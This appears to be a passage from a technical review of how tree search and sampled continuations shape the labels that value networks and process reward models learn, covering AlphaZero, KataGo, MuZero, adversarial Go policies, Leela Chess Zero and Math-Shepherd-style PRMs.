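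Testing such a system only with its usual beam search would miss the model's error. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) therefore proposes evaluating translation models with an exact search for their k highest-scoring translations, which also finds those that beam search misses. A similar test could be misleading for a graphical model fitted using approximate inference, because the model can perform poorly under exact inference and still perform excellently under the approximate method.

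## Value networks trained on games played by tree search

In programs of the AlphaZero family, a tree search plays the games from which the value network learns, so the search can affect what the network learns during training. In machine translation, by contrast, developers added beam search to a model that was already trained. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaZero in 2017 to learn chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The method began with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

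### The value of the searching player

The network has two outputs. For a position s, the policy head gives each legal move a a probability P(s,a), and the value head gives an estimate v(s) of the game's result. On each turn, Monte Carlo tree search spends a budget of B visits, with v as its leaf evaluation. In place of the UCT rule, it chooses the move that maximises

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)),

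where Q and N mean the same as in UCT, and the second term sends early visits to the moves that the policy favours. The program then picks its move with probability

π_B(a|s) = N(s,a)^{1/T} / Σ_b N(s,b)^{1/T},

where a lower temperature T favours the most-visited move more strongly.

At the end of the game, training adjusts the policy head towards the visit proportions and the value head towards the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The best possible prediction of z is its average,

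V_B(s) = E[ z | both sides choose their moves from π_B, starting at s ].

The search budget affects the learned value through π_B. Suppose White wins if it finds a certain sacrifice and loses otherwise. The raw policy plays the sacrifice 10 per cent of the time, and a search of 800 visits plays it 70 per cent of the time. The position is then worth −0.8 for the raw network, 0.4 for the searching player and 1 under perfect play. AlphaZero's value head learns the searching player's value of 0.4. The budget also affects which positions arise in the games.

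Real training runs mix games from several players. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a chess program trained for 2.5 days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Its search budget rose in stages from 300 to 800 visits per move, and each training batch could include games from different stages. The program added random noise to the policy at the root of each search to explore unusual moves. About half the games began after a few random moves and the rest from archived positions. If a game reached the length limit, the program labeled it using a final search instead of a result.

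Resignation can put errors into the labels. If the program resigns a position it wrongly evaluates as lost, the game is labelled a loss, which agrees with the wrong evaluation. Braun therefore disabled resignation in 20 per cent of games and recorded how often the program would have resigned a game that it went on to draw or win. The program could use a resignation threshold only after at least 100 such tests, and if the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the error rate was at most 2.5 per cent.

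Unlike the objectives of the optimal-reward methods, neither training loss rewards the network for working well inside the search. The value head can therefore learn a search artifact only from its labels, when V_B differs from the value at the budget used in play.

That difference is probably smaller than in the best-of-n example. There, more draws could only raise the value of prefix B, but a larger search budget in a two-player game strengthens both sides, so some of the effects cancel. If stronger search brings both players closer to perfect play, the values for two large budgets should also be close.

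### AlphaGo's component tests

AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, used tree search in play but trained its networks without it. One policy network learned to predict the moves of human experts. A second started as a copy of the first, improved through self-play, and then won more than 80 per cent of its games against the first. The value network then learned to predict the results of games in which the second policy played both sides.

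When DeepMind tested combinations of these parts inside the search, the weaker, human-trained policy worked better as the source of candidate moves. DeepMind suggested that this was because human players consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. A search can recover from a poor first choice if the policy also gives the right move some probability. Developers who compared the policies only by playing them against each other without search would have chosen the wrong one for this search.

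The ranking was reversed for value networks, and one trained on games by the stronger policy worked better in the search than one trained on games by the human-trained policy. We should expect this if the stronger policy's results were closer to those of the full program.

Neither value network was trained on games played by search, yet AlphaGo beat the European champion five games to none. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, cites AlphaGo as evidence that games played directly from a policy can be good enough to train a decent value network. The mismatch between training and play evidently did not ruin the scores, though these tests don't show how much better a network trained on search games would have been.

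### KataGo's treatment of search noise

KataGo, Wu's open-source Go program in the AlphaZero family, uses two techniques that reduce how much the search's quirks affect what the network learns.

The first deals with exploration. KataGo replaces a quarter of the policy at the root with random noise, so that the search will try moves the network would ignore. But a good move may look bad at first and get no further visits. KataGo therefore guarantees each root move that the search has tried a minimum number of playouts (passes down the tree),

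n_forced = √(2 · P(s,a) · total playouts).

A move with a probability of 2 per cent in a search of 600 playouts gets at least √24 playouts, or about five. Most of these moves are bad, and if their playouts stayed in the training target, the policy would learn to favour them. KataGo therefore removes the forced playouts before training, except those that the selection rule would have chosen anyway because the move did well in the search. It also drops any move left with a single playout. Wu calls this step policy target pruning.

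The second device, playout cap randomisation, deals with a conflict between training the value head and training the policy head. Each game gives the value head only one result, so it benefits from many quick games. The policy head needs deep searches, because a shallow search mostly repeats the policy's existing output. KataGo's main run initially used 600 playouts on a random quarter of turns and 100 on the rest, and later raised these to 1,000 and 200. It trained only on positions from the deeply searched turns.

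Wu removed each device in a separate training run of about two days. The full system reached 1,329 Elo, compared with 1,276 without forced playouts and pruning and 1,242 without playout cap randomisation. Wu estimated that forced playouts and pruning sped up learning by a factor of about 1.25, and playout cap randomisation by about 1.37. The randomised budget also beat fixed budgets of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600 playouts.

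With the later settings, KataGo averaged 400 playouts per turn during training, with 200 on three turns out of four. Wu then tested the program at 1,600. For the value head, more training games apparently mattered more than labels that matched the budget used in play. In the earlier formula's terms, the extra games reduced the ordinary error by more than any artifact from the smaller searches added, though Wu measured playing strength and not the two kinds of error separately.

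*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) added the same devices to Go-Exploit, a version of AlphaZero that begins some self-play games from archived positions. Each device improved Go-Exploit's learning curve. Braun tried a similar mixture of 600-visit and 150-visit searches in chess and abandoned it. The 150-visit searches used 42.9 per cent of the search budget without producing main training examples, and chess games are short enough that results are less scarce than in Go.

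The most efficient search budget for training can be very small. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested 2 to 64 rollouts per move in 9×9 Go while holding the total computation for self-play fixed. About 8 rollouts worked best. Deeper searches allowed fewer network updates within that limit, so this result doesn't show that 8 rollouts produce more accurate labels.

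### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero is given the rules of its game, so it can compute the position after any sequence of moves. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, has to learn a model to do this. The model turns an observation into a list of numbers, the latent state, and then predicts the next latent state and reward for each action. Training only requires accurate predictions of rewards, values and policies, so the model doesn't have to reproduce the next screen or board.

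He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, write the value target as

Σ_{k=0}^{n−1} γ^k r_{t+k} + γ^n v^MCTS_{t+n},

where r is the observed reward, γ is the discount factor and v^MCTS is the search's own estimate n steps later. The search therefore affects the target through the actions that earned the rewards as well as through the final estimate. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets a variant of MuZero's loss as an attempt to learn a value-equivalent model, one that gives the right values for a chosen set of policies even if it is wrong about everything else. A model can satisfy this condition for the policies that produced its data and fail for others.

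He and colleagues tested for this in two small control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and in the Atari game Breakout, using 20 to 30 separately trained agents for each. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real environment would give. Errors were near zero for short sequences and grew with sequence length, even for the agent's own policy. They were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Models from early in training also made large errors on the same agent's later, better policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though less clearly in Breakout.

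He and colleagues then replaced the policy's move probabilities in the search with equal ones, and ran the search with either the learned model or the true environment. They also replaced the value head with random simulations, so that its accuracy would not affect the comparison. With equal probabilities, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and did much worse than planning with the true environment in Cart Pole. In Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, restoring the policy improved planning with the learned model more than planning with the true environment.

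Equal probabilities make any search harder, but the runs with the true environment control for that, so the extra loss comes from the learned model. In Cart Pole, the equal-probability search followed trajectories with larger prediction errors, which supports the explanation that the policy normally keeps the search on actions where the model is accurate. The true reward for a sequence of actions is the same under every search, so this is ordinary error and not an artifact in the strict sense. But the search used in training influenced where that error would be small.

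*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) reports a more favourable result. MuZero was trained to reconstruct observations from its latent states in 9×9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. The model again became less accurate over longer simulations, but planning corrected enough of the errors for MuZero to perform well. The two results are compatible because this study examined MuZero's normal planning, while He and colleagues found the worst failures after removing the policy.

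### States that the search avoids

A search can also prevent a value function from learning about dangers. In *Surprising Negative Results for Generative Adversarial Tree Search*, Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019) tried to improve a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the value of each action from experience and normally acts without search. They added a learned model that generated future screens, used it to search up to five steps ahead, and evaluated the leaves with the DQN's values.

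Across five Atari games, the search improved on the plain DQN only in Pong, where the gain was limited and the search had received much more tuning. More than a year of changes to the training data, exploration and optimiser did not help. The theory had been more encouraging. If the leaf values are wrong by at most e_Q, searching H steps reduces their contribution to the error to at most γ^H e_Q. The model's own errors add to this, but the generated screens were very accurate.

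Azizzadenesheli and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a goldfish looking for a bucket of gold in a grid that also contains sharks. Suppose the initial values wrongly favour swimming down towards the sharks. A DQN agent soon hits one, gets a reward of −1 and corrects the value. An agent that searches two steps ahead detects the shark and turns right. It survives, but its value for swimming down stays wrong, and the same thing happens in the next column. The agent learns about the sharks only when a random exploratory move kills it, perhaps much later.

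The experiment used a 10×10 grid, and the search had a perfect model of the environment. A search ten steps deep earned the most reward. Searches of one or two steps did better than the plain DQN early in training but worse later. Training on imagined steps from the search as well as real ones did not solve the problem, because after the agent turned right, the short search no longer reached the sharks.

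The error bound still holds, but it takes e_Q as given, and here the search increased e_Q. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in this test, a two-step search also removes only 2 per cent of the leaf error. The experiment rules out a bad model as the cause. It supports the proposed explanation but doesn't test it directly, because it reports the agents' rewards and not their value errors near the sharks. Measuring those errors would show whether they are largest in the states that the search avoids, as expected from the quiescence example.

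AlphaZero is partly protected against this problem because noise and varied starting positions bring unusual states into the training games, and every position receives the game's final result as its label. But this helps only if the games include the right kind of unusual state.

### Blind spots in Go programs

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found that KataGo badly misjudges some groups that form a ring. They trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring and then captures it. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

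| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 72% |

KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players. The last two rows rest on only 50 games each, but the adversary's win rate is high even with a wide margin of error. KataGo typically predicted a win with more than 99 per cent confidence for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. A search that stops earlier averages leaf values that share the same false confidence, so the averaging does not correct the error.

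The weakness extends beyond one network. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a new network using 32 visits. But after further training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5 per cent at 100,000.

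*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was a later KataGo network with more of this training. The second alternated between training an adversary and retraining KataGo, for nine rounds. The third was a new program that used a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. New or retrained adversaries beat all three at high budgets.

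| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. Another adversary beat the network from the nine rounds of retraining in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Each round also worked well against the adversary used in it, so the networks could learn to handle particular rings. They did not learn a rule that covered new ones, although human players find the variations easy.

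Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side punishes a mistake that both make. This explanation concerns the training games and isn't specific to tree search, because self-play without search could leave the same gap, and KataGo's raw network also loses to the adversary. Training one network on games with search and another on games without it, then attacking both, would help separate the effects of self-play and search.

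### Playing strength at larger budgets

Against ordinary opponents, AlphaZero-style networks usually benefit from far more search per move than they used in training. Braun trained a network with at most 800 visits per move and tested it with up to 100,000 against Stockfish. The network's rating at each visit count comes from the opponent closest to it in strength.

| Visits per move | Elo rating |
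|---|---|
| No search | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The program was still gaining strength at the largest search budget, which was 125 times the highest used in training. Each tenfold increase in budget added less than the one before, with gains falling from 469 rating points to 137. The exact gains are uncertain because the two opponents used at 100 visits produced ratings 128 points apart, and searches of 10,000 visits or more ran several branches in parallel, which slightly weakens play. These problems are far too small to explain the overall rise.

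DeepMind saw the same pattern in the original program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than two leading programs did, Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained many networks to play the board game Hex. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Jones found that developers can trade training computation against search during play at a predictable rate. Such a regular trade would be surprising if networks became unreliable whenever the search budget changed.

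In simpler games, adding simulations eventually stops improving play. *AlphaDDA* (2021) varied the number of simulations for fixed AlphaZero networks and found no significant change in rating beyond about 40 simulations in Connect4 or 200 in Othello. An earlier study of MuZero, cited by He and colleagues, found that planning during evaluation added little to the policy alone in most domains, perhaps because the policy had already learned nearly everything the search could find.

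These results are strong evidence against a large, harmful dependence on the training budget. A value head trained at 800 visits may still give the wrong value for a game played at 100,000, but the extra search more than compensates for the error. The results don't rule out a smaller effect. Measuring it would require training value networks at two budgets on equal numbers of games and testing both at each budget.

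The strength gains are also consistent with the blind spots, because search corrects some errors more easily than others. When errors differ from leaf to leaf, a larger search can average many of them out, and it can sometimes reach the end of the game without using the value head. When the network makes the same mistake about every position with a certain kind of ring, the search has to look past the capture to discover the mistake. This second kind of error barely affects a rating against ordinary opponents, because such positions seldom arise.

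### Look-ahead inside chess networks

Training on search results can also teach a network to do some of the looking ahead itself. In Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program in the AlphaZero family, the policy head learns to predict how the search will divide its visits among moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) tested this network with search turned off, on puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves.

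In one test, researchers took the network's internal activity for a slightly altered position and inserted it into the run for the original position, one square at a time. Changing the activity at the squares where future moves would land had an unusually large effect on the network's preference for the right first move. They also found a part of the network that passes information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. Cutting this link made the right move much less likely in some puzzles. Cruz (2025) extended the analysis in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How it does so varies greatly with the position.

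This look-ahead is useful knowledge, not a search artifact. If a sacrifice forces checkmate two moves later, that fact holds at any search budget. The network also uses it with no search running. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports that bots using Leela's policy alone earned Lichess ratings of 2,099 to 2,306. The look-ahead probes tested the policy head. The value head shares most of the network and could use the same information, but the probes do not establish that it does.

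Sandmann and colleagues also read off the move that the network would choose after each of its layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the solution ranked first in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but the last layers gave safer moves a higher ranking, often above a winning sacrifice. When the researchers altered the network's activity to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

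Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the training target caused the network's overcautious play by running Leela's original self-play search on the puzzles. The search put an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits on the right move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it. The puzzles probably never came up in training, and a preference for safety that works in ordinary games carried over to them. By the earlier definition, this is ordinary error, not an artifact of the network relying on search to correct its caution, although the training games influenced where the error occurs.

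In 97.0 per cent of these puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy chose. With enough search, the full program recovered the solutions, but it needed more visits with the policy from the last layer than with the policy from the second-to-last layer. On puzzles that the policy already solved, using the last layer made the search more successful.

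## Process reward models labelled by sampled continuations

AlphaZero's value head learns to predict how a game will end when the program plays on from a given position using search. Most process reward models (PRMs) learn in much the same way. A language model continues a solution from a given step several times, and the step's label depends on how many continuations reach the known answer. This avoids the expense of having people read each step, but the labels depend on the model that writes the continuations.

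### Labels from a completer

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) set out the version that most later work follows. They sampled solutions to problems with known answers and split them into steps. From each step, a 7-billion-parameter model called the completer wrote eight continuations. A step's hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, and its soft label is the fraction that reach it. They trained their PRM on hard labels for about 440,000 solutions.

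*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) applies the method to simple arithmetic, with ten continuations per step. In one problem, x is 51,290, y is 90,718, and the task is to find 3x, 2y and 3x + 2y. The solution gives 3x as 153,770, which is 100 too low. A continuation that uses this number gets the wrong total, but one that recalculates 3x can still get the correct total, 335,306. If one of the ten continuations does so, the hard label marks the faulty step as good.

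Labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step takes 80 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this number by using binary search to find the first error. The search tests a step in the middle, then looks later in the solution if any continuation succeeds and earlier if none does. The method also stores the continuations in a Monte Carlo search tree so they can be reused for other labels. However, if the middle step is sound but every continuation from it happens to fail, the binary search moves to the wrong half. Wei and colleagues list several later systems that also use tree search to produce step labels. In these systems, the search influences which prefixes get labels, as search influences which positions get labels in AlphaZero's self-play.

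### The number of samples

If the completer succeeds from a step with probability p, then K continuations produce a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K.

| Completer's success rate | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 30% | 76% | 94% | 99.7% |

The same formula gave the value of prefix B under best-of-n with a perfect selector. A PRM that fits any-of-8 labels exactly therefore predicts how often a system would succeed if it drew eight continuations and always recognised a correct one. Its scores are too high for a system that writes a single continuation. The formula rises with p, so the prefixes keep their order, but the gaps between them change. Success rates of 0.3 and 0.9 become 0.94 and almost exactly 1, which affects any wrapper that averages or multiplies scores.

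Soft labels avoid this inflation because they estimate p itself, so extra samples only reduce the noise. With eight samples and p = 0.5, the label's standard deviation is still about 0.18.

Both kinds of label measure how well the completer can reach the correct answer from a step, not whether the step itself is correct. Suppose the completer reaches the correct answer 10 per cent of the time from a wrong step, and 30 per cent of the time from a right step on a harder problem. With 4 samples, the hard label marks the wrong step as correct 34 per cent of the time and the right step as wrong 24 per cent of the time. With 16 samples, it almost never marks the right step as wrong, but it marks the wrong step as correct 81 per cent of the time. The sum of the two error rates is lowest at 5 samples, where the wrong step is still marked correct 41 per cent of the time and the right step is marked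 wrong 17 per cent of the time. If the completer succeeded more often from the wrong step than from the right one, even the exact success rates would rank the wrong step higher.

### Agreement with human judgement

Wang, Li and colleagues checked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With four continuations per step from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86 per cent accurate. Accuracy fell when they sampled more continuations, which they attribute to wrong steps being labelled correct. This is expected, because each extra continuation gives a wrong step another chance to reach the right answer. The labels also got markedly worse when they removed the test questions from the completer's training data, so a step's label can depend on whether the completer has seen the problem before.

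Agreement is lower on competition problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven completers with human labels and found accuracies between 61 and 67 per cent. A 32-billion-parameter completer reached 63 per cent, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one reached 67. A stronger completer reaches the correct answer from more of the right steps, but also from more of the wrong ones, which are then labelled correct.

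*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that, in solutions where experts had marked the first error, some labels placed it too early and others too late. Labels that were too early came mostly from questions the completer rarely solved. Those that were too late came mostly from questions the completer usually solved when it was a strong mathematics model, but were spread more evenly across questions when it was a weaker general model.

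Sampling more continuations doesn't remove these mistakes, because it only makes the value labels more precise. A label that reflects the completer's ability to recover from a wrong step is an error only if the developer wanted to label whether the step was correct.

### ProcessBench and the Qwen study

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests step judgement on 3,400 solutions by twelve language models. The problems come from GSM8K (grade-school problems), MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, listed roughly from easiest to hardest. The scorer has to find the earliest error or report that there is none. Annotators did not mark later errors, because it is debatable whether a step that follows correctly from a wrong number is itself correct. At least three experts had to agree on each solution, and the team discarded about 30 per cent for lack of agreement.

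The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one, so a scorer that approves everything gets zero.

Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5 per cent contained a faulty step on GSM8K, 18.8 per cent on MATH, 32.2 per cent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 per cent on Omni-MATH. Step labels inferred from the final answer are therefore least reliable on hard problems.

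In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team compared three sources of labels. They trained PRMs on labels from sampled continuations, on labels from a 72-billion-parameter model asked to judge each step, and on human labels from the public dataset PRM800K. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and as the selector in best-of-8.

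| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Sampled (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judged by a model (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two rows with Qwen's data use identical solutions, so the 6.4-point gap on ProcessBench comes from the labels. The comparison with human labels is less controlled because the solutions differ, but the human-labelled set gave the best result despite being much smaller.

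The averages don't show that the ranking reverses between benchmarks. On GSM8K, the reward model trained on Qwen's sampled labels scored 74.0 and the one trained on human labels scored 68.2. On OlympiadBench, the sampled-label model scored 19.4 and the human-label model 50.7. A completer's success is a fair guide to a step's correctness only when the completer can solve most of the problems.

Zhang and colleagues combined the two automatic methods by keeping a solution only if the sampled labels and the judging model placed the first error at the same step. A PRM trained on the remaining 40 per cent or so of the data did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judged labels. They applied the same filter to a larger set for their released models, which scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model with no PRM training,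 scored 87.9 when asked to find the error.

### What best-of-8 conceals

The last three rows of the table rank in the opposite order on best-of-8 from their order on ProcessBench. Their best-of-8 scores differ by at most one point, and all four PRMs did worse than a majority vote among the eight answers (66.2). Still, a developer who chose by best-of-8 would have picked the sampled labels and got a PRM 16 points worse at finding errors.

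Best-of-8 counts only the final answer, so a PRM gains by giving a high score to a right answer with faulty reasoning and may lose by marking it down for the fault. Zhang and colleagues tested several PRMs on solutions of this kind. Comparing these results with their results for all faulty solutions gives a fairly direct test of what each PRM has learned. The figures below are averages over the three harder problem sets, since GSM8K has only seven such cases.

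| Labels used to train the PRM | First errors found, all faulty solutions | First errors found, right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled (Math-Shepherd's data) | 10% | 5% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 38% | 37% |

Both PRMs started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. When a solution contains a wrong step but still reaches the right final answer, the PRM trained on sampled continuations detects the error half as often, while the human-labelled PRM's detection rate barely changes. These errors therefore aren't much harder to spot, and the drop probably occurs because wrong steps were labelled correct when a sampled continuation still reached the right answer.

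Zhang and colleagues also report a drift towards scoring the final answer. For four public PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, more than 40 per cent of solutions had their lowest step score on the last step, which usually states the answer. If the wrapper rates a solution by its lowest step score, the last step determines the rating of these solutions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers optimising PRMs for best-of-n, but sampled labels would produce it even if developers didn't do so. A wrong solution might have success rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 at its earlier steps, but the rate at the last step is 0 because nothing is left to continue, so even a value model with no error would score that step lowest.

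The way the wrapper combines step scores matters for the same reason. Multiplying them makes sense if each score is the chance that one step is correct, but if each is the chance of eventual success, multiplying counts the same risk repeatedly. A solution whose steps all score 0.9 then gets 0.59 over five steps and 0.35 over ten. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for their PRMs trained on sampled labels, and that the product or minimum worked better for the others. This pattern did not hold for Math-Shepherd's own PRM, where the last score gave 64.1, the product 64.2 and the minimum 64.5.

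### Progress under a chosen prover

Zhang and colleagues note that value models may suit search better than correctness scores, since the generator can't necessarily finish from a correct step. Setlur and colleagues go further and choose the completer, which they call the prover, for its effect on the generator. Their process advantage verifiers (PAVs) predict a step's progress,

A^μ(step) = Q^μ(after the step) − Q^μ(before the step),

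where Q^μ is the success rate of prover μ. The search then ranks steps by Q^π + αA^μ, where Q^π is the generator's own success rate and α sets the weight of progress.

Subtracting the success rate before a step from the rate after it separates the step's effect from the quality of the prefix. In one of the paper's examples, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and another raises it by 0.20. A beam search that ranks by Q^π alone keeps the step that lowers the chance, because that step started from a better prefix.

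A prover's success rate has to differ between the generator's good and bad steps, which rules out very weak provers as well as the very strong ones described earlier. In one test, reinforcement learning with success rates from a strong prover produced a generator that only rephrased the question, because the prover could still solve the problem afterwards. The prover's ranking of steps also must not contradict the generator's too often, or the two terms of the score will favour different steps. Using the generator as its own prover adds nothing in reinforcement learning, because the standard update already includes the same differences in success rate.

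Best-of-K versions of the generator often meet both conditions. Suppose the generator succeeds with probability 0.10 after one step and 0.20 after another.

| K | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Here a best-of-4 prover separates the steps best. On a harder problem, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05, the difference is 0.11 for K = 4 and 0.33 for K = 32. The best prover therefore depends on how hard the problem is for the generator.

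These numbers come from the same formula as the any-of-K label. Hard labels from the generator's own continuations already measure success under a best-of-K prover, where the labelling budget sets K. Setlur and colleagues instead choose K deliberately and use the change in the prover's success rate from one step to the next.

In their beam-search tests with a 2-billion-parameter generator, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. When they used whole models as provers, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover for the 27-billion-parameter generator than that generator itself. Beam search with PAVs was over 8 per cent more accurate than best-of-n with an outcome reward model, but that comparison changes both the search procedure and the scorer. Beam search with PAVs was also about eight times as compute-efficient as beam search with Q^π alone, which is better evidence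 for the progress term because the search procedure is the same.

This is a good argument that dependence on a completer isn't always a defect, provided nobody treats the score as a measure of correctness. A PAV gives no credit for a valid restatement of the problem, and it can reward a mistaken step that leads the prover to the answer. Its score also depends on the particular prover and generator, which matters if developers later replace either one.

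### Human labels on solutions chosen by a model

The PRM800K dataset uses human labels instead of a completer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step. A step's label therefore does not depend on anyone's ability to finish the solution, but a model chose which solutions people saw.

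Lightman and colleagues wanted solutions that would fool their best PRM, so they collected most of the data in ten rounds. In each round they sampled many solutions per problem, ranked them with the current PRM, and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. They then retrained the PRM on all the labels so far. Because of this selection, only 13.2 per cent of the solutions from these rounds reached the correct final answer, compared with 85.1 per cent in a small earlier phase without it.

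*Let's Verify Step by Step* simulated the strategy of labelling convincing wrong answers, using a large PRM to label training data for smaller PRMs because human labelling was too expensive to test the strategy directly. The strategy was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling answers chosen at random. Retraining the selecting model between rounds was unstable in this simulation and brought no improvement.

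The selection closely resembles best-of-n, since both look for the solutions a PRM rates highest. It therefore concentrates human effort on mistakes that a search would be likely to pick. In the earlier formula, the procedure affects the ordinary error e(s) but not the target. Because the selection also filters for wrong answers, PRM800K has few examples of faulty reasoning that reaches a right answer. Judging by the detection rates of 38 and 37 per cent above, this shortage did little harm.

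### Labelling methods of 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods still use sampled continuations but aim to remove the completer's influence on the labels. Xie and colleagues have a language model check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step being labelled, and count it as a failure if it did. With one 7-billion-parameter completer, this raised label accuracy from 61 per cent to between 68 and 71 per cent, depending on which model did the checking. The PRM's ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 to 44.3, then to 57.4 after further rounds of training in which the PRM's own prediction replaced any label that differed strongly from it. The check can't help when continuations from a correct step fail, because a failed continuation doesn't show which step was wrong.

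Ding and colleagues divide each soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole question, capping the result at 1. If a strong completer solves a question 80 per cent of the time and succeeds from a given prefix 40 per cent of the time, the label is 0.5. A weak completer with rates of 20 and 10 per cent gives the same label. This works to the extent that a bad step lowers both completers' success rates by the same proportion, but often it won't, because a strong completer can recover from the step. Their PRM scored 59.1 on ProcessBench.

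*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a similar idea to code, labelling each step by its success rate relative to the previous step's. Reviewers changed 10.2 per cent of the 450 labels they checked. That is far less disagreement than Xie and colleagues found, but the reviewers were correcting existing labels, which usually produces more agreement than labelling from scratch.

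Researchers still disagree about how to label steps from which very few sampled continuations succeed. Zhang and colleagues tried every threshold for marking a step good, from one success in eight continuations to seven in eight, and found that PRMs got worse as the threshold rose. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that steps marked good on very few successes act like reversed labels and harm training. Both can be right if it is best to leave such steps out, since a higher threshold marks them as bad and some of them are sound.

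The number of samples may also vary from step to step. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) starts with 6 continuations and allows up to 32. This requires soft labels, because under the any-success rule, which passes a step if at least one continuation succeeds, a step with a 10 per cent success rate per continuation would pass 47 per cent of the time with 6 samples and 97 per cent with 32.

Other work changes the scorer, but what it learns still depends on the sampling procedure. *StepWiser* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a judge that reasons about a step before rating it, but its training labels still come from sampled continuations. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from final outcomes and keeps updating the reward model on the generator's latest solutions, so the scores are tied to the current generator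 by design.

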